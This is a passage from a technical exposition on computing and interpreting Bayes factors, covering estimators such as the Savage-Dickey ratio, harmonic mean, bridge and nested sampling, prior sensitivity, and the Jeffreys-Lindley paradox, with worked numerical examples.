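For nested models there is an exact shortcut that requires fitting only the richer model. Suppose the simpler model fixes $\theta$ at $\theta_0$ and has no other parameters. Its evidence is then the likelihood at $\theta_0$. Evaluating Rougier and Priebe's starting identity at $\theta_0$ gives the richer model's evidence as that same likelihood times the prior density, divided by the posterior density. The likelihood cancels from the ratio, leaving

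$$B_{01} = \frac{p(\theta_0 \mid D, M_1)}{p(\theta_0 \mid M_1)}.$$

The Bayes factor for the simpler model is the posterior density at the fixed value divided by the prior density there. In the normal-mean test with $\tau = 1$, the posterior is normal with mean 0.198 and standard deviation 0.0995, so its density at zero is 0.553. The prior density at zero is 0.399, so the Bayes factor is 1.39, which matches the exact answer.

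People usually estimate the posterior density at $\theta_0$ from MCMC samples, for example with a smoothed histogram. This works well unless $\theta_0$ lies far out in the tail. If $\theta_0$ is five posterior standard deviations from the centre of a normal posterior, only about one sample in 3.5 million falls beyond it. The method is therefore least reliable when the evidence against the simpler model is strongest. If the models share other parameters, the ratio needs a correction unless the simpler model's prior for those parameters equals the richer model's prior given $\theta = \theta_0$.

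### Averaging over samples from the prior

The most direct method is to average the likelihood over parameter values drawn from the prior, as Murray and Ghahramani did for their grid. The estimate is unbiased, but its accuracy depends on how many draws land where the likelihood is high.

For the free-mean model with $\tau = 1$, 1,000 draws give the evidence to within about 8 per cent. A model with ten independent parameters, each narrowed by the data to the same degree, would need about 40 billion draws for an error of 10 per cent. With fewer draws the estimate is usually too low, because most runs miss the small region that contributes most of the total. Simple averaging was the least accurate of the 19 methods in the tree comparison.

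Importance sampling improves on this by drawing from a distribution $q(\theta)$ that resembles the posterior, then averaging likelihood × prior / $q$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for sampling some regions more often than the prior would. Fourment and colleagues used their gamma approximation as $q$. With 10,000 draws per tree, their estimates were about as accurate as those from the best method in the comparison and took about a thousandth of the time. $q$ needs tails at least as heavy as the posterior's, or a few draws with very large weights can dominate the average.

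### Why the harmonic mean estimator fails

It is tempting to reuse the posterior samples from an ordinary fit. Averaging the likelihood over them would overstate the evidence, because they already favour parameter values that fit well. However, the average of one over the likelihood has the right value:

$$\int \frac{1}{P(D \mid \theta, M)}\; p(\theta \mid D, M)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{P(D \mid M)}.$$

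The harmonic mean estimator averages $1/\text{likelihood}$ over posterior samples and inverts the result. Michael Newton and Adrian Raftery proposed it in 1994. In the discussion of their paper, Radford Neal warned that it could fail badly, and later called it the "worst Monte Carlo method ever".

The trouble comes from samples with a very low likelihood, which are rare but each add a huge number to the average. The variance of the average is finite only if the integral of prior / likelihood is finite. In the normal-mean test, the prior falls off as $e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}$ and one over the likelihood grows roughly as $e^{n\theta^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the integral is infinite unless $\tau$ is smaller than the standard error of 0.1. The variance is therefore infinite for all three priors in the earlier table.

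A run may look stable and still be wrong. Widening $\tau$ from 1 to 10 divides the free-mean model's evidence by about ten but hardly changes its posterior, so the samples are nearly the same under both priors, and so is the estimate from a run of practical length. The estimate therefore misses the penalty that the evidence is supposed to supply. *Marginal Likelihood Computation via Arrogance Sampling* (2011) remarks that the estimator remained popular despite not working.

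Several newer methods fix the harmonic mean estimator by averaging $\varphi(\theta) / (\text{likelihood} \times \text{prior})$ over posterior samples, where $\varphi$ is a probability density the user chooses. The original estimator uses the prior as $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is instead uniform over a region where the posterior is high, and zero elsewhere, no sample can contribute a huge number to the average. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) trains a machine learning model to find a suitable $\varphi$.

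Naderi, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating evidence via bounded harmonic means*, cover the region of high posterior density with several non-overlapping ellipsoids, whose volumes have an exact formula. Several ellipsoids can cover a posterior with several peaks, whereas a single one may miss a peak or include the empty space between two. The method uses half of the samples to place the ellipsoids and the other half to compute the average. In the paper's simulations, its estimates varied less than those from earlier fixes to the harmonic mean estimator.

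### Moving from the prior to the posterior in steps

Thermodynamic integration, which biologists call path sampling, connects the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. Each is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power $t$. At $t = 0$ this is the prior, and at $t = 1$ it is the posterior. The log evidence is the area under a curve:

$$\ln P(D \mid M) = \int_0^1 \big\langle \ln P(D \mid \theta, M) \big\rangle_t \, dt,$$

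where the brackets denote an average over the distribution at power $t$. You choose a ladder of values of $t$, run MCMC at each, average the log likelihood, and add up the area numerically.

The curve usually climbs steeply near $t = 0$. In the normal-mean test with $\tau = 1$, the average log likelihood at $t = 0$ is 52 below the maximum log likelihood, and at $t = 1$ it is 0.5 below. Measured relative to that maximum, the exact area under the curve is $-2.33$, the log of the Occam factor. Joining the points with straight lines over ten equal steps gives $-3.97$, which makes the evidence about five times too small. Ten steps crowded towards zero, at $t = (i/10)^5$ for $i = 0$ to 10, give $-2.49$, which makes the evidence about 15 per cent too small.

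Fourment and colleagues used 50 values of $t$, which took nearly 50 times as long as methods that need one MCMC run. A variant that starts from a fitted reference distribution instead of the prior was the most accurate of the 19 methods compared. Despite the longer running time, they recommend this family of methods as the best general-purpose choice for comparing models of evolution.

Bridge sampling often reaches similar accuracy from a single MCMC run. It compares the posterior samples with samples from a convenient distribution $q$, usually a normal distribution fitted to the posterior. For a weighting function $h(\theta)$,

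$$P(D \mid M) = \frac{\text{average of } h \times \text{likelihood} \times \text{prior, over samples from } q}{\text{average of } h \times q, \text{ over posterior samples}}.$$

The best $h$ gives most weight to the region where the two distributions overlap. This $h$ depends on the unknown evidence, so the software starts with a guess, computes an estimate, updates $h$ and repeats until the estimate settles. In the tree comparison, bridge sampling performed about as well as path sampling. Bridge sampling becomes unreliable when $q$ and the posterior hardly overlap. If the MCMC run never reached one of the posterior's peaks, $q$ will probably miss it as well, and the estimate will be too low.

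Nested sampling, which John Skilling introduced in 2004, works inwards from the whole prior:

1. Draw a set of $N$ "live" points from the prior.
2. Record the lowest likelihood among them and remove that point.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, restricted to places where the likelihood is higher than the recorded value.
4. Repeat until the remaining region can add almost nothing to the total.

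Each round multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about $e^{-1/N}$, so with $N = 400$ live points that share falls to one ten-billionth after about 9,200 rounds. The evidence is the sum of each recorded likelihood times the share of the prior removed in that round. The random error in the log evidence is roughly $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/N}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from prior to posterior. For the free-mean model with $\tau = 1$, that is $\sqrt{1.83/400}$, or about 0.07.

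This error estimate assumes that step 3 works perfectly. Drawing a fresh point from the restricted prior becomes harder as the region shrinks, and the calculation misses a narrow peak if no live point lands on it early. Nested sampling was slow and inaccurate for fixed evolutionary trees, but it was among the more reliable methods for planets. Even for planets, combining several runs of the popular program MultiNest raised the estimate, and Nelson and colleagues concluded that single runs often missed substantial parts of the integral.

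### Models whose posterior is not a Gaussian peak

Both the Laplace approximation and the BIC assume that, with enough data, the posterior becomes a single Gaussian peak. In many models this never happens. For example, a mixture model might describe data as coming from two groups, each with its own mean. If the second group's share is zero, its mean has no effect on the likelihood, which is therefore constant along a line of parameter values. The curvature along that line is zero, so the volume in the Laplace formula becomes infinite.

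Statisticians call such models singular. Neural networks are singular for a similar reason, because a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how the evidence behaves in these models for large $n$:

$$\ln P(D \mid M) \approx \ln P(D \mid \theta_0, M) - \lambda \ln n + (m-1)\ln\ln n.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a parameter setting that predicts new data as well as the model can, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity. In an ordinary model $\lambda = k/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the BIC's penalty. In a singular model $\lambda$ is usually smaller, so the BIC overstates the penalty.

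The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much of the prior predicts almost as well as $\theta_0$. The share of the prior that loses at most $\varepsilon$ in average predictive accuracy relative to $\theta_0$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. For one ordinary parameter, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value, so the share is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda$ is one half.

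The mean in the normal-mean test could instead be a product $ab$ of two unknown numbers, as in a tiny linear network. If the true mean is zero, the good region is shaped like a cross, because the product is zero whenever either number is. Its share of the prior is roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. With 1,000 measurements, the BIC subtracts 6.9 for the two parameters, while Watanabe's formula subtracts $3.45 - 1.93$, or about 1.5. Both leave out a constant that depends on the prior.

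The learning coefficient depends on the unknown true distribution, and exact values are known for only some models. Watanabe's WBIC avoids the need for it by using a single point on the thermodynamic curve, the average log likelihood at $t = 1/\ln n$. In the normal-mean test with $\tau = 1$, this gives $-2.21$ for the log of the Occam factor, close to the exact $-2.33$. The WBIC still requires MCMC samples that cover the whole singular region, which are difficult to obtain in a large network.

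### Learning the evidence from simulations

All the methods so far need a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, but some models exist only as simulators. For example, a program can generate an epidemic from a set of infection rates, but computing the probability of one particular epidemic would mean summing over every possible sequence of unrecorded infections.

Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, estimate the evidence from simulated data. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate a data set from each draw, and discard the parameters. The data sets are then samples from the model's predictive distribution, and the evidence is the density of that distribution at the real data. To estimate it, they train a normalising flow, a neural network that learns probability densities, on the simulated data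 sets and evaluate it at the real data. This resembles counting how often a simulated coin gives exactly 15 heads, except that the network can estimate a density even where exact matches would never occur. They use the method to compare explanations of reinfection in a historical influenza epidemic.

To check the network, they train a classifier to tell the data sets it generates from simulated ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the network has not learned the distribution properly. Passing this check is less reassuring when the real data lie far from nearly all the simulations, because the network then has to extrapolate. Its error may be largest for a badly fitting model, where the Bayes factor would be most extreme. Normalising flows also assume continuous data and may work poorly when each data set contains very many numbers.

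Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, train a network to predict the posterior probabilities of models without computing the evidence. Their method, PRISM, handles families of models built from optional components, such as the terms of an equation. Users can change the prior preference for simple models without retraining. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a Bayes factor. With a day of training, predictions remained accurate for families of up to about a billion models, then worsened for larger families as the training covered a smaller share of the possibilities.

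### Checking an estimate

The planet test shows why an estimate needs checking. The teams' evidence estimates differed by a factor of about 3 for the model with no planets and by a factor of more than 10,000 for the model with three. All the teams used the same priors and likelihood, so the differences came entirely from the computation, including possible programming mistakes. The error bars from most methods were far too small to account for these differences.

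Teams that repeated the whole calculation and used the spread between runs reported more plausible error estimates. Each repeat should start from different points and use different random numbers. But repeats cannot reveal an error that affects every run. For example, thermodynamic integration with ten equal steps would give about $-3.97$ in the normal-mean test every time.

A second method can reveal such errors if it fails for different reasons. The harmonic mean is a poor check on bridge sampling because both may use the same posterior samples and miss the same peak. Nested sampling is a better check because it starts from the whole prior.

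The error is best stated on the natural log of the evidence, because it then carries over easily to the Bayes factor. If two models' log evidences have independent errors of 0.3 each, the log Bayes factor, which is their difference, has an error of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42$. This corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in the Bayes factor itself, so a reported value of 5 could easily be 3.3 or 7.6.

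The remaining check is to run the same code on simulated data with a known answer. The evidence for a linear model with Gaussian noise can be calculated exactly, and the model can have as many parameters as the real one. It tests the code and the effect of dimension, but its posterior has only one peak. If the real posterior may have several peaks, a better test is a likelihood that is the sum of two well-separated normal curves, whose integral is also exact. Simulating data from each candidate model tests the whole comparison, since the model that generated the data should usually have the higher evidence.

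## Choosing priors and testing how far the answer depends on them

The choice of prior often matters little when estimating a parameter, because with enough data different priors lead to almost the same estimate. It matters more when comparing models. In the earlier test of a normal mean, suppose one analyst gives the mean a prior standard deviation $\tau$ of 1 and another gives it 10. After a million measurements their estimates agree to about one part in a million, but their Bayes factors still differ by a factor of ten.

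More measurements change the best fit and the width of the posterior in the same way for both analysts. But the evidence also depends on the prior density at the estimate, which stays ten times lower for the second analyst however many measurements they take.

This disagreement is harmless when the effect is large. If the true mean is not zero, the best-fit likelihood ratio between the models grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so a factor of ten soon stops affecting which model is favoured. The prior width matters most when the effect is small, absent or poorly measured.

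### How wide a prior for Mercury's orbit

Jefferys and Berger's comparison of Einstein's theory with a "fudged" Newtonian one, described earlier, shows how an analyst can justify a prior's width and then test it. The width here is the standard deviation, 50 arc-seconds per century, of the fudged theory's prior for the shift in Mercury's orbit. The measured shift, 41.6 ± 1.4, comes from a 1921 paper by the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who was arguing against relativity. Jefferys and Berger read the 1.4 as a "probable error", a range that contains half of all errors, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0.

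Under Einstein's theory the measured value is normally distributed around 42.9 with standard deviation 2.0, so its density at 41.6 is 0.16. Under the fudged theory the prior uncertainty and the measurement error combine to give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50^2+2^2} = 50.04$, and the density at 41.6 is 0.0056. The ratio is 28.6 in favour of Einstein's theory, which counts as "strong" on the Jeffreys scale.

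The prior had to come from what astronomers knew apart from this measurement. Newton's theory had worked very well, so small departures from it were more believable than large ones, and many of the proposed repairs could have moved the orbit either way. This suggests a prior that is symmetric and highest at zero. Its width came from the other planets, because an influence that shifted Mercury's orbit by 100 arc-seconds per century would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers of the 1920s to notice. A standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds per century puts a shift of that size two standard deviations from zero.

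Jefferys and Berger concede that 50 is still rather arbitrary, so they recalculate the Bayes factor for every possible standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10, a shift as large as 41.6 would be very surprising under the fudged theory, and the factor in favour of Einstein rises to about 17,000. A standard deviation of 500 spreads the fudged theory's probability so thinly that the factor is about 200. The lowest factor that any normal prior centred on zero can give is 27.76, at a standard deviation of about 42.

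The prior need not be normal either. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and never rises with distance from it, the Bayes factor for Einstein is at least about 15. The prior that comes closest to this limit is uniform from about −46 to 46, which is just wide enough to cover the measured value comfortably.

The limit depends partly on the prior being symmetric. If a particular repair could only push the orbit forward, a uniform prior from 0 to 46 would double the density at the measured value and halve the limit to about 7.5. With no restriction on the prior, someone could put all of it on 41.6 and the fudged theory would come out slightly ahead, but that prior would be based on the very measurement the theory is supposed to predict.

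### When the width decides which model wins

In less clear-cut cases, a change of width can reverse the result. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, works out exactly where this happens in the normal-mean test. If the estimate is more than one standard error from zero, there is a single "flip point". Narrower priors favour the free mean and wider ones favour zero. Writing $k = n\tau^2/\sigma^2$, the flip point solves

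$$(1+k)\ln(1+k) = z^2 k.$$

With 50 measurements, noise of standard deviation 1 and an estimate two standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor starts to favour the zero mean once the prior standard deviation $\tau$ exceeds 0.99. The Bayes factor for the zero mean is 0.83 at $\tau = 0.8$ and 1.47 at $\tau = 1.5$. Lovric concludes that a Bayes factor mixes the data with the prior too thoroughly to be an objective measure of evidence.

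This example is less damaging than it sounds, because both analysts should regard their evidence as negligible. Starting from even odds, the first ends with a probability of 0.55 for a non-zero mean and the second with 0.59 for a zero mean. When the result is three standard errors from zero, the evidence favours a zero mean only if $\tau$ exceeds 12.7, a prior width that few people would defend. Lovric's large-sample example is more troubling. With 5,000 measurements and a result just significant at the 5 per cent level, the Bayes factor for a zero mean ranges from 0.62 at $\tau = 0.05$ to 20.7 at $\tau = 2$.

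Cosmologists face this problem with dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The standard model keeps dark energy's density constant, and a popular extension adds two parameters that let its behaviour change over time. The team behind DESI, an instrument that maps galaxies, combined its data with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and reported a 3.1-standard-deviation preference for the extension. In *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) used the same combination of data and found a log Bayes factor of −0.57 ± 0.26 for the extension, which is 1.8 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy.

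Their priors for the two extra parameters are uniform, from −3 to 1 and from −3 to 2. Under a uniform prior, the evidence is inversely proportional to the volume the prior covers, as long as that volume contains the region that fits the data well. Halving both ranges without cutting into that region would therefore quadruple the extension's evidence and change the result to 2.3 to 1 in its favour. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) warns that extending these ranges downward can change the conclusion, and that physical reasoning offers little help in setting them because the extension is a convenient description that isn't derived from a theory. Ranges matter only for parameters that the data constrain. *Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* (2026) halved the range of an unconstrained parameter and found that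 the log evidence changed by less than 0.1.

Sometimes the data are a larger source of doubt than the prior. When Ong and colleagues added a supernova catalogue with its original calibration, the Bayes factor was about 28 in favour of evolving dark energy. With the recalibrated catalogue, it was 1.35 in favour of constant dark energy. Quadrupling the prior volume would have reduced the first figure only to about 7, so the calibration mattered far more than a prior change of that size.

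### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the observed one if the mean is zero. Suppose several experiments of different sizes all give a p-value of exactly 0.05, so every average lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the normal-mean formula gives the following results.

| Measurements | Observed average | Bayes factor for the zero mean | Probability of a zero mean, from even odds |
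|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 14.7 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 147 | 0.99 |

A conventional test at the 5 per cent level rejects a mean of zero in all four experiments, but in the largest the Bayes factor favours zero by 147 to 1, a conflict known as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Because the factor grows as $\sqrt n$, the conflict still appears under a stricter significance level, but at a larger sample size.

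The statistician Dennis Lindley made the paradox famous in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had described it repeatedly from 1935 and regarded it as a central feature of his tests. He thought it would rarely matter in practice, and by 1937 had met only one real case. It concerned the orbit of Venus, where an unexplained motion estimated from 12,319 observations was 3.5 times its standard error. The p-value was 0.0004, but Jeffreys's Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no real motion. The formula used for the table would give about 4 to 1 in favour of a real motion, so he presumably used a wider prior.

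The rows of the table describe separate experiments, not stages of one experiment as it collects more data. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that if the mean is zero, the number of standard errors keeps fluctuating as the sample grows. If the mean is not zero, that number increases without limit, and both methods eventually reject zero. A conventional tester can also reduce the conflict by demanding a smaller p-value in larger samples. Wagenmakers and Ly note that Egon Pearson, one of the founders of conventional testing, called this "quite legitimate".

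### Jeffreys's defence

Jeffreys thought the Bayes factor was right and the fixed threshold wrong. As the sample grows and the p-value stays constant, the zero-mean model predicts the result just as well as before. The free-mean model does steadily worse, because an ever smaller share of the values it allows is close to the estimate, which shrinks toward zero. If the mean could have been anywhere in a wide range, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to fall so close to zero. Jeffreys's rule was to adopt the hypothesis that requires the less remarkable coincidence.

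A second argument starts from the requirement that data can support a simple hypothesis. As Wagenmakers and Ly put it, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses should support a fair coin more than 5 heads in 10. If results that match the simple hypothesis support it more strongly as the sample grows, the point where the evidence is neutral must move more standard errors away from the value that hypothesis predicts. In a table Jeffreys published in 1936, that point is 2.04 standard errors away for 100 observations and 3.33 for 100,000.

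Wagenmakers and Ly also adapt an example from the statistician Jack Good that needs no prior width. A bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and someone draws 19,000 times, replacing the ball each time. White comes up 9,690 times, or 51 per cent. The p-value for an even split is about 0.006, so a conventional test rejects it. But the nearest alternative is six white balls, which would give white about 60 per cent of the time, and the data are vastly more probable with five white balls than with six. The p-value measures only how badly an even split fits and doesn't take into account that every other possible split fits worse.

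In Good's example, any uneven split in the bag must differ from an even split by some minimum amount. A nonzero continuous mean has no minimum distance from zero, so critics can accept Good's example and still reject Jeffreys's tests.

### Objections to testing an exact zero

José Bernardo, another Bayesian statistician, takes the paradox as a reason to stop giving a single value its own share of the prior probability. If the true mean is very small but not zero, the test will wrongly favour zero at some sample sizes. Many critics add that in most fields no effect is exactly zero, so the tested hypothesis is false.

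Jeffreys replied that the aim is to predict well, and that no test can show the special value to be exactly true. Suppose a breeding experiment gives 459 plants of one type and 137 of another, where Mendel's theory predicts three to one. A geneticist would predict the next experiment from the 3:1 ratio rather than the observed 459:137, and Jeffreys thought this would usually give better predictions. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, defend an exact zero as an approximation to a small interval around it. The approximation works only while the interval is narrow compared with the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, so it can fail in a very large sample.

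Wagenmakers and Ly go further and replace the sceptic's exact zero with a narrow normal prior of standard deviation $\tau_0$, which they compare with a wider one of standard deviation $\tau_1$. At a fixed p-value, a large enough sample still favours the narrow model, so the paradox remains without an exact zero. It is weaker, though, because the Bayes factor approaches $\tau_1/\tau_0$ instead of growing without limit. With $\tau_1 = 1$ and $\tau_0 = 0.1$, it can never exceed 10, and reaching the 147 in the table would require $\tau_0$ below 0.007. Bernardo's objection is therefore strongest against very large Bayes factors for an exact zero in fields where small effects are everywhere.

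Others object that when the paradox appears, the free-mean model's prior must have been too wide. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that anyone can say this after seeing a small estimate, and that if this objection were always allowed, no data could ever support a mean of zero. Their reply does not apply to a prior that was unreasonable before anyone saw the data.

Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, discusses such a case, a psychokinesis experiment in which people tried to influence a random device by thought. Of 104,490,000 trials, 52,263,470 went the intended way, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Testing a fair coin against an unknown bias with a uniform prior, as in the earlier coin example, gives a probability of 0.92 that there was no influence, or a Bayes factor of about 12. But under that prior a success rate of 90 per cent is as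 plausible as one of 50.01 per cent, and Berger calls the prior highly questionable. He suggests a uniform prior from $1/2 - r$ to $1/2 + r$, where $r$ is the largest influence anyone would expect.

The Bayes factor in favour of no influence is then about $24r$ over most of the range, and it falls to 1 when $r$ is 0.042. If believers in psychokinesis had said beforehand that it could shift the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the factor would be 42 to 1 in favour of an influence. The excess need not come from thought, because a slight bias in the device would also produce it, and neither model allows for such a bias. Jeffreys suspected that conflicts of this kind often mean that both hypotheses are wrong.

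### Bartlett's problem and improper priors

Bartlett's problem arises when the prior widens while the data stay the same, whereas in the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox the sample grows under a fixed prior. It is named after Maurice Bartlett, who raised it in a 1957 comment on Lindley's paper. As the prior widens, the Bayes factor for zero grows without limit, whatever the data. Even an estimate five standard errors from zero, based on 100 measurements, counts in favour of zero once $\tau$ exceeds about 27,000 times the noise. Bartlett called the result for an infinitely wide prior a "silly answer". Jeffreys had noticed the difficulty in 1935.

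Writers often use the name "Jeffreys-Lindley paradox" for both problems. Villa and Walker (2015), for instance, define the paradox in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* by letting the prior variance go to infinity. The mathematics is the same, since $n$ and $\tau^2$ enter the formula only as a product. A larger sample with the same p-value has an estimate closer to zero, which is a reason to take zero more seriously, but widening the prior gives no such reason. Robert still finds the result coherent, because someone who is completely undecided about the alternative has given no definite alternative to choose.

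This rules out a habit that works well in estimation. To express ignorance about a mean, people often use a flat prior, with the same density $c$ at every value from minus to plus infinity. It is called improper because its total probability is infinite. In estimation this does no harm, since $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. In the Bayes factor for the zero mean it stays:

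$$B_{01} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-z^2/2}.$$

Nothing determines $c$. With 100 measurements, $\sigma = 1$ and $z = 2$, choosing $c = 1$ gives a Bayes factor of 0.54 for the zero mean, which favours the free mean, while choosing $c = 0.01$ gives 54, which favours the zero mean. Always using $c = 1$ doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the units. An analyst who switches from metres to centimetres and again sets $c = 1$ makes the prior a hundred times denser, which changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 100.

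An improper prior causes less trouble for a parameter that both models share, such as the noise level. If both use the same prior for it, the constant cancels from the ratio. Robert considers this convenient but says treating the two constants as equal has no real mathematical justification. He also discusses replacing the log evidence with other scores for a model's predictions, some of which do not involve the constant. These scores can be used to pick a model, but the size of the difference between two scores has no absolute meaning, so it can't be converted into odds.

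### Default priors

When knowledge of the subject doesn't suggest a width, many analysts use a standard prior. One is the unit-information prior, which sets $\tau$ equal to the noise in a single measurement and is implicit in the BIC. Another is the Cauchy distribution, which Jeffreys preferred. It looks like a normal curve but has much heavier tails, so very large effects are not practically impossible under it. Half of its probability lies within one scale unit of zero. Popular software for psychologists sets that unit to 0.707 standard deviations.

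A default width prevents analysts from choosing the width after seeing the result and makes studies easier to compare, but the Bayes factor still depends on it. In Lovric's example with 50 measurements, a Cauchy scale of 0.6 gives a Bayes factor of 0.9 in favour of zero effect, the default of 0.707 gives almost exactly 1, and a scale of 1 gives 1.3. The default also assigns a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.707 standard deviations in either direction, which is far too high for a field where effects are usually small.

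Some proposals make the default prior depend on the sample size. Bartlett suggested narrowing the prior in larger studies, reasoning that researchers who expect small effects collect more data. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, so that the Bayes factor no longer depends on it. Wagenmakers and Ly object to Bartlett's version because the free-mean model comes to resemble the zero-mean model as the sample grows, so even a huge study could never strongly support a mean of zero. They add that researchers also collect large samples because they have money or online surveys are cheap.

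### Letting part of the data set the prior

Intrinsic Bayes factors, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996, start from an improper prior and use a few measurements to make it proper. *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* calls these measurements a training sample, and a minimal one if no smaller part of it would be enough. For the normal mean a single measurement $x_1$ will do. It turns the flat prior into a normal distribution centred on $x_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, which then serves as the prior for the other $n-1$ measurements. The Bayes factor becomes

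$$B_{01} = \sqrt{n}\;e^{-z^2/2}\;e^{x_1^2/2\sigma^2},$$

and the arbitrary constant has gone. *Bayesian model selection* (2021), which applies the method to measurements of physical constants, explains that a minimal training sample leaves as much data as possible for the comparison itself.

However, the result depends on which measurement goes first, as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) notes. With $n = 100$ and $z = 2$, a first measurement of 0 gives a Bayes factor of 1.35 in favour of the zero mean, and a first measurement of 2 gives 10. The usual solution is to average over all possible training samples, but *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) lists several versions: arithmetic, geometric, harmonic, median and expected.

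Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, avoids choosing a training sample. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power $b$ and uses this weakened version to make the prior proper. The remaining power, $1-b$, does the comparing. *Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) sets $b = m/n$, where $m$ is the size of a minimal training sample. For the normal mean $b$ is $1/n$, and

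$$B_{01} = \frac{1}{\sqrt b}\;e^{-(1-b)z^2/2}.$$

The table shows the results of these methods for the running example of 100 measurements with an average of 0.2. The intrinsic figures are calculated assuming that the individual measurements scatter about as much as expected for $\sigma = 1$.

| Method | Bayes factor for the zero mean |
|---|---|
| Normal prior, $\tau = \sigma$ | 1.39 |
| Cauchy prior, scale $0.707\sigma$ | 1.31 |
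| Fractional, $b = 1/n$ | 1.38 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic average | about 1.9 |
| Intrinsic, geometric average | about 2.3 |

All five methods slightly favour zero, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. A single measurement can locate the mean only to within about $\sigma$, so every method here results in a prior roughly as wide as the noise. The arithmetic intrinsic factor, for example, matches a normal prior with $\tau = 1.4\sigma$. None of the methods uses information about the likely size of the effect. An analyst with good reason to expect effects of about $0.1\sigma$ would get a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of the free mean.

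Intrinsic Bayes factors can also favour the wrong model. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) tested them on data simulated from two competing models. When the first model was true, the intrinsic factors nearly always favoured it. When the second was true, there were some parameter values for which they were more likely to favour the first.

### Reporting a range

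A Bayes factor calculated with one prior doesn't show how much the result depends on that prior, so many statisticians recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of priors. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery gave this advice in an influential 1995 review, according to *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026). *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) describes a method that replaces the single Bayes factor with a continuous curve.

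*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares several variants of the dialogue with a baseline version. For the variant that gives the study its title, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference rose from 4.56 to 9.11 to 17.70 as the prior standard deviation doubled from 10 to 20 to 40. All three values favour no difference, but the Bayes factor grows almost exactly in proportion to the width of the prior. The lower figures are more appropriate for a reader who thinks differences of 40 points are unrealistic.

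Bayes factors of 38.5, 11.4 and 9.33 favoured a difference between the variant without facts and the baseline. They should halve at each step if the prior is much wider than the posterior, but they do not. This is probably due to sampling error, because the study used the Savage-Dickey ratio, which is unreliable when the tested value lies far out in the posterior's tail.

The range should cover the priors that informed people might defend before seeing the data. Jefferys and Berger used the other planets to do this for Mercury. It also helps to report the flip point, which is $\tau = 0.70$ in the running example, so that a reader who expected smaller effects than that can see that the result would reverse.

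For a given set of data, the choice of prior can raise the Bayes factor for an effect only so far. Berger and Sellke showed that with a p-value of 0.05 and even prior odds, the probability of a zero mean cannot fall much below 0.3 under any prior that is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it. The Bayes factor for an effect is then at most about 2.4. Even a prior placed entirely on the observed value gives only 6.8. Support for a zero mean has no such limit, because it keeps growing as the prior widens. Anyone reporting a large Bayes factor for a simple model therefore needs to justify the width of the rival model's prior, unless the factor stays large under every reasonable prior, as it does for Mercury.

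For complex models, a sensitivity analysis can take a long time, because each new width normally requires fitting the model again. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, get the whole curve from one extra fit:

1. Compute the Bayes factor in the usual way at one reference width, $\tau_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Fit the richer model again with $\tau$ as an unknown parameter, using a uniform prior over the range of interest.
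3. Estimate the posterior density of $\tau$ from the samples.
4. Multiply the reference Bayes factor for the richer model by the density at any other $\tau$, divided by the density at $\tau_{\text{ref}}$.

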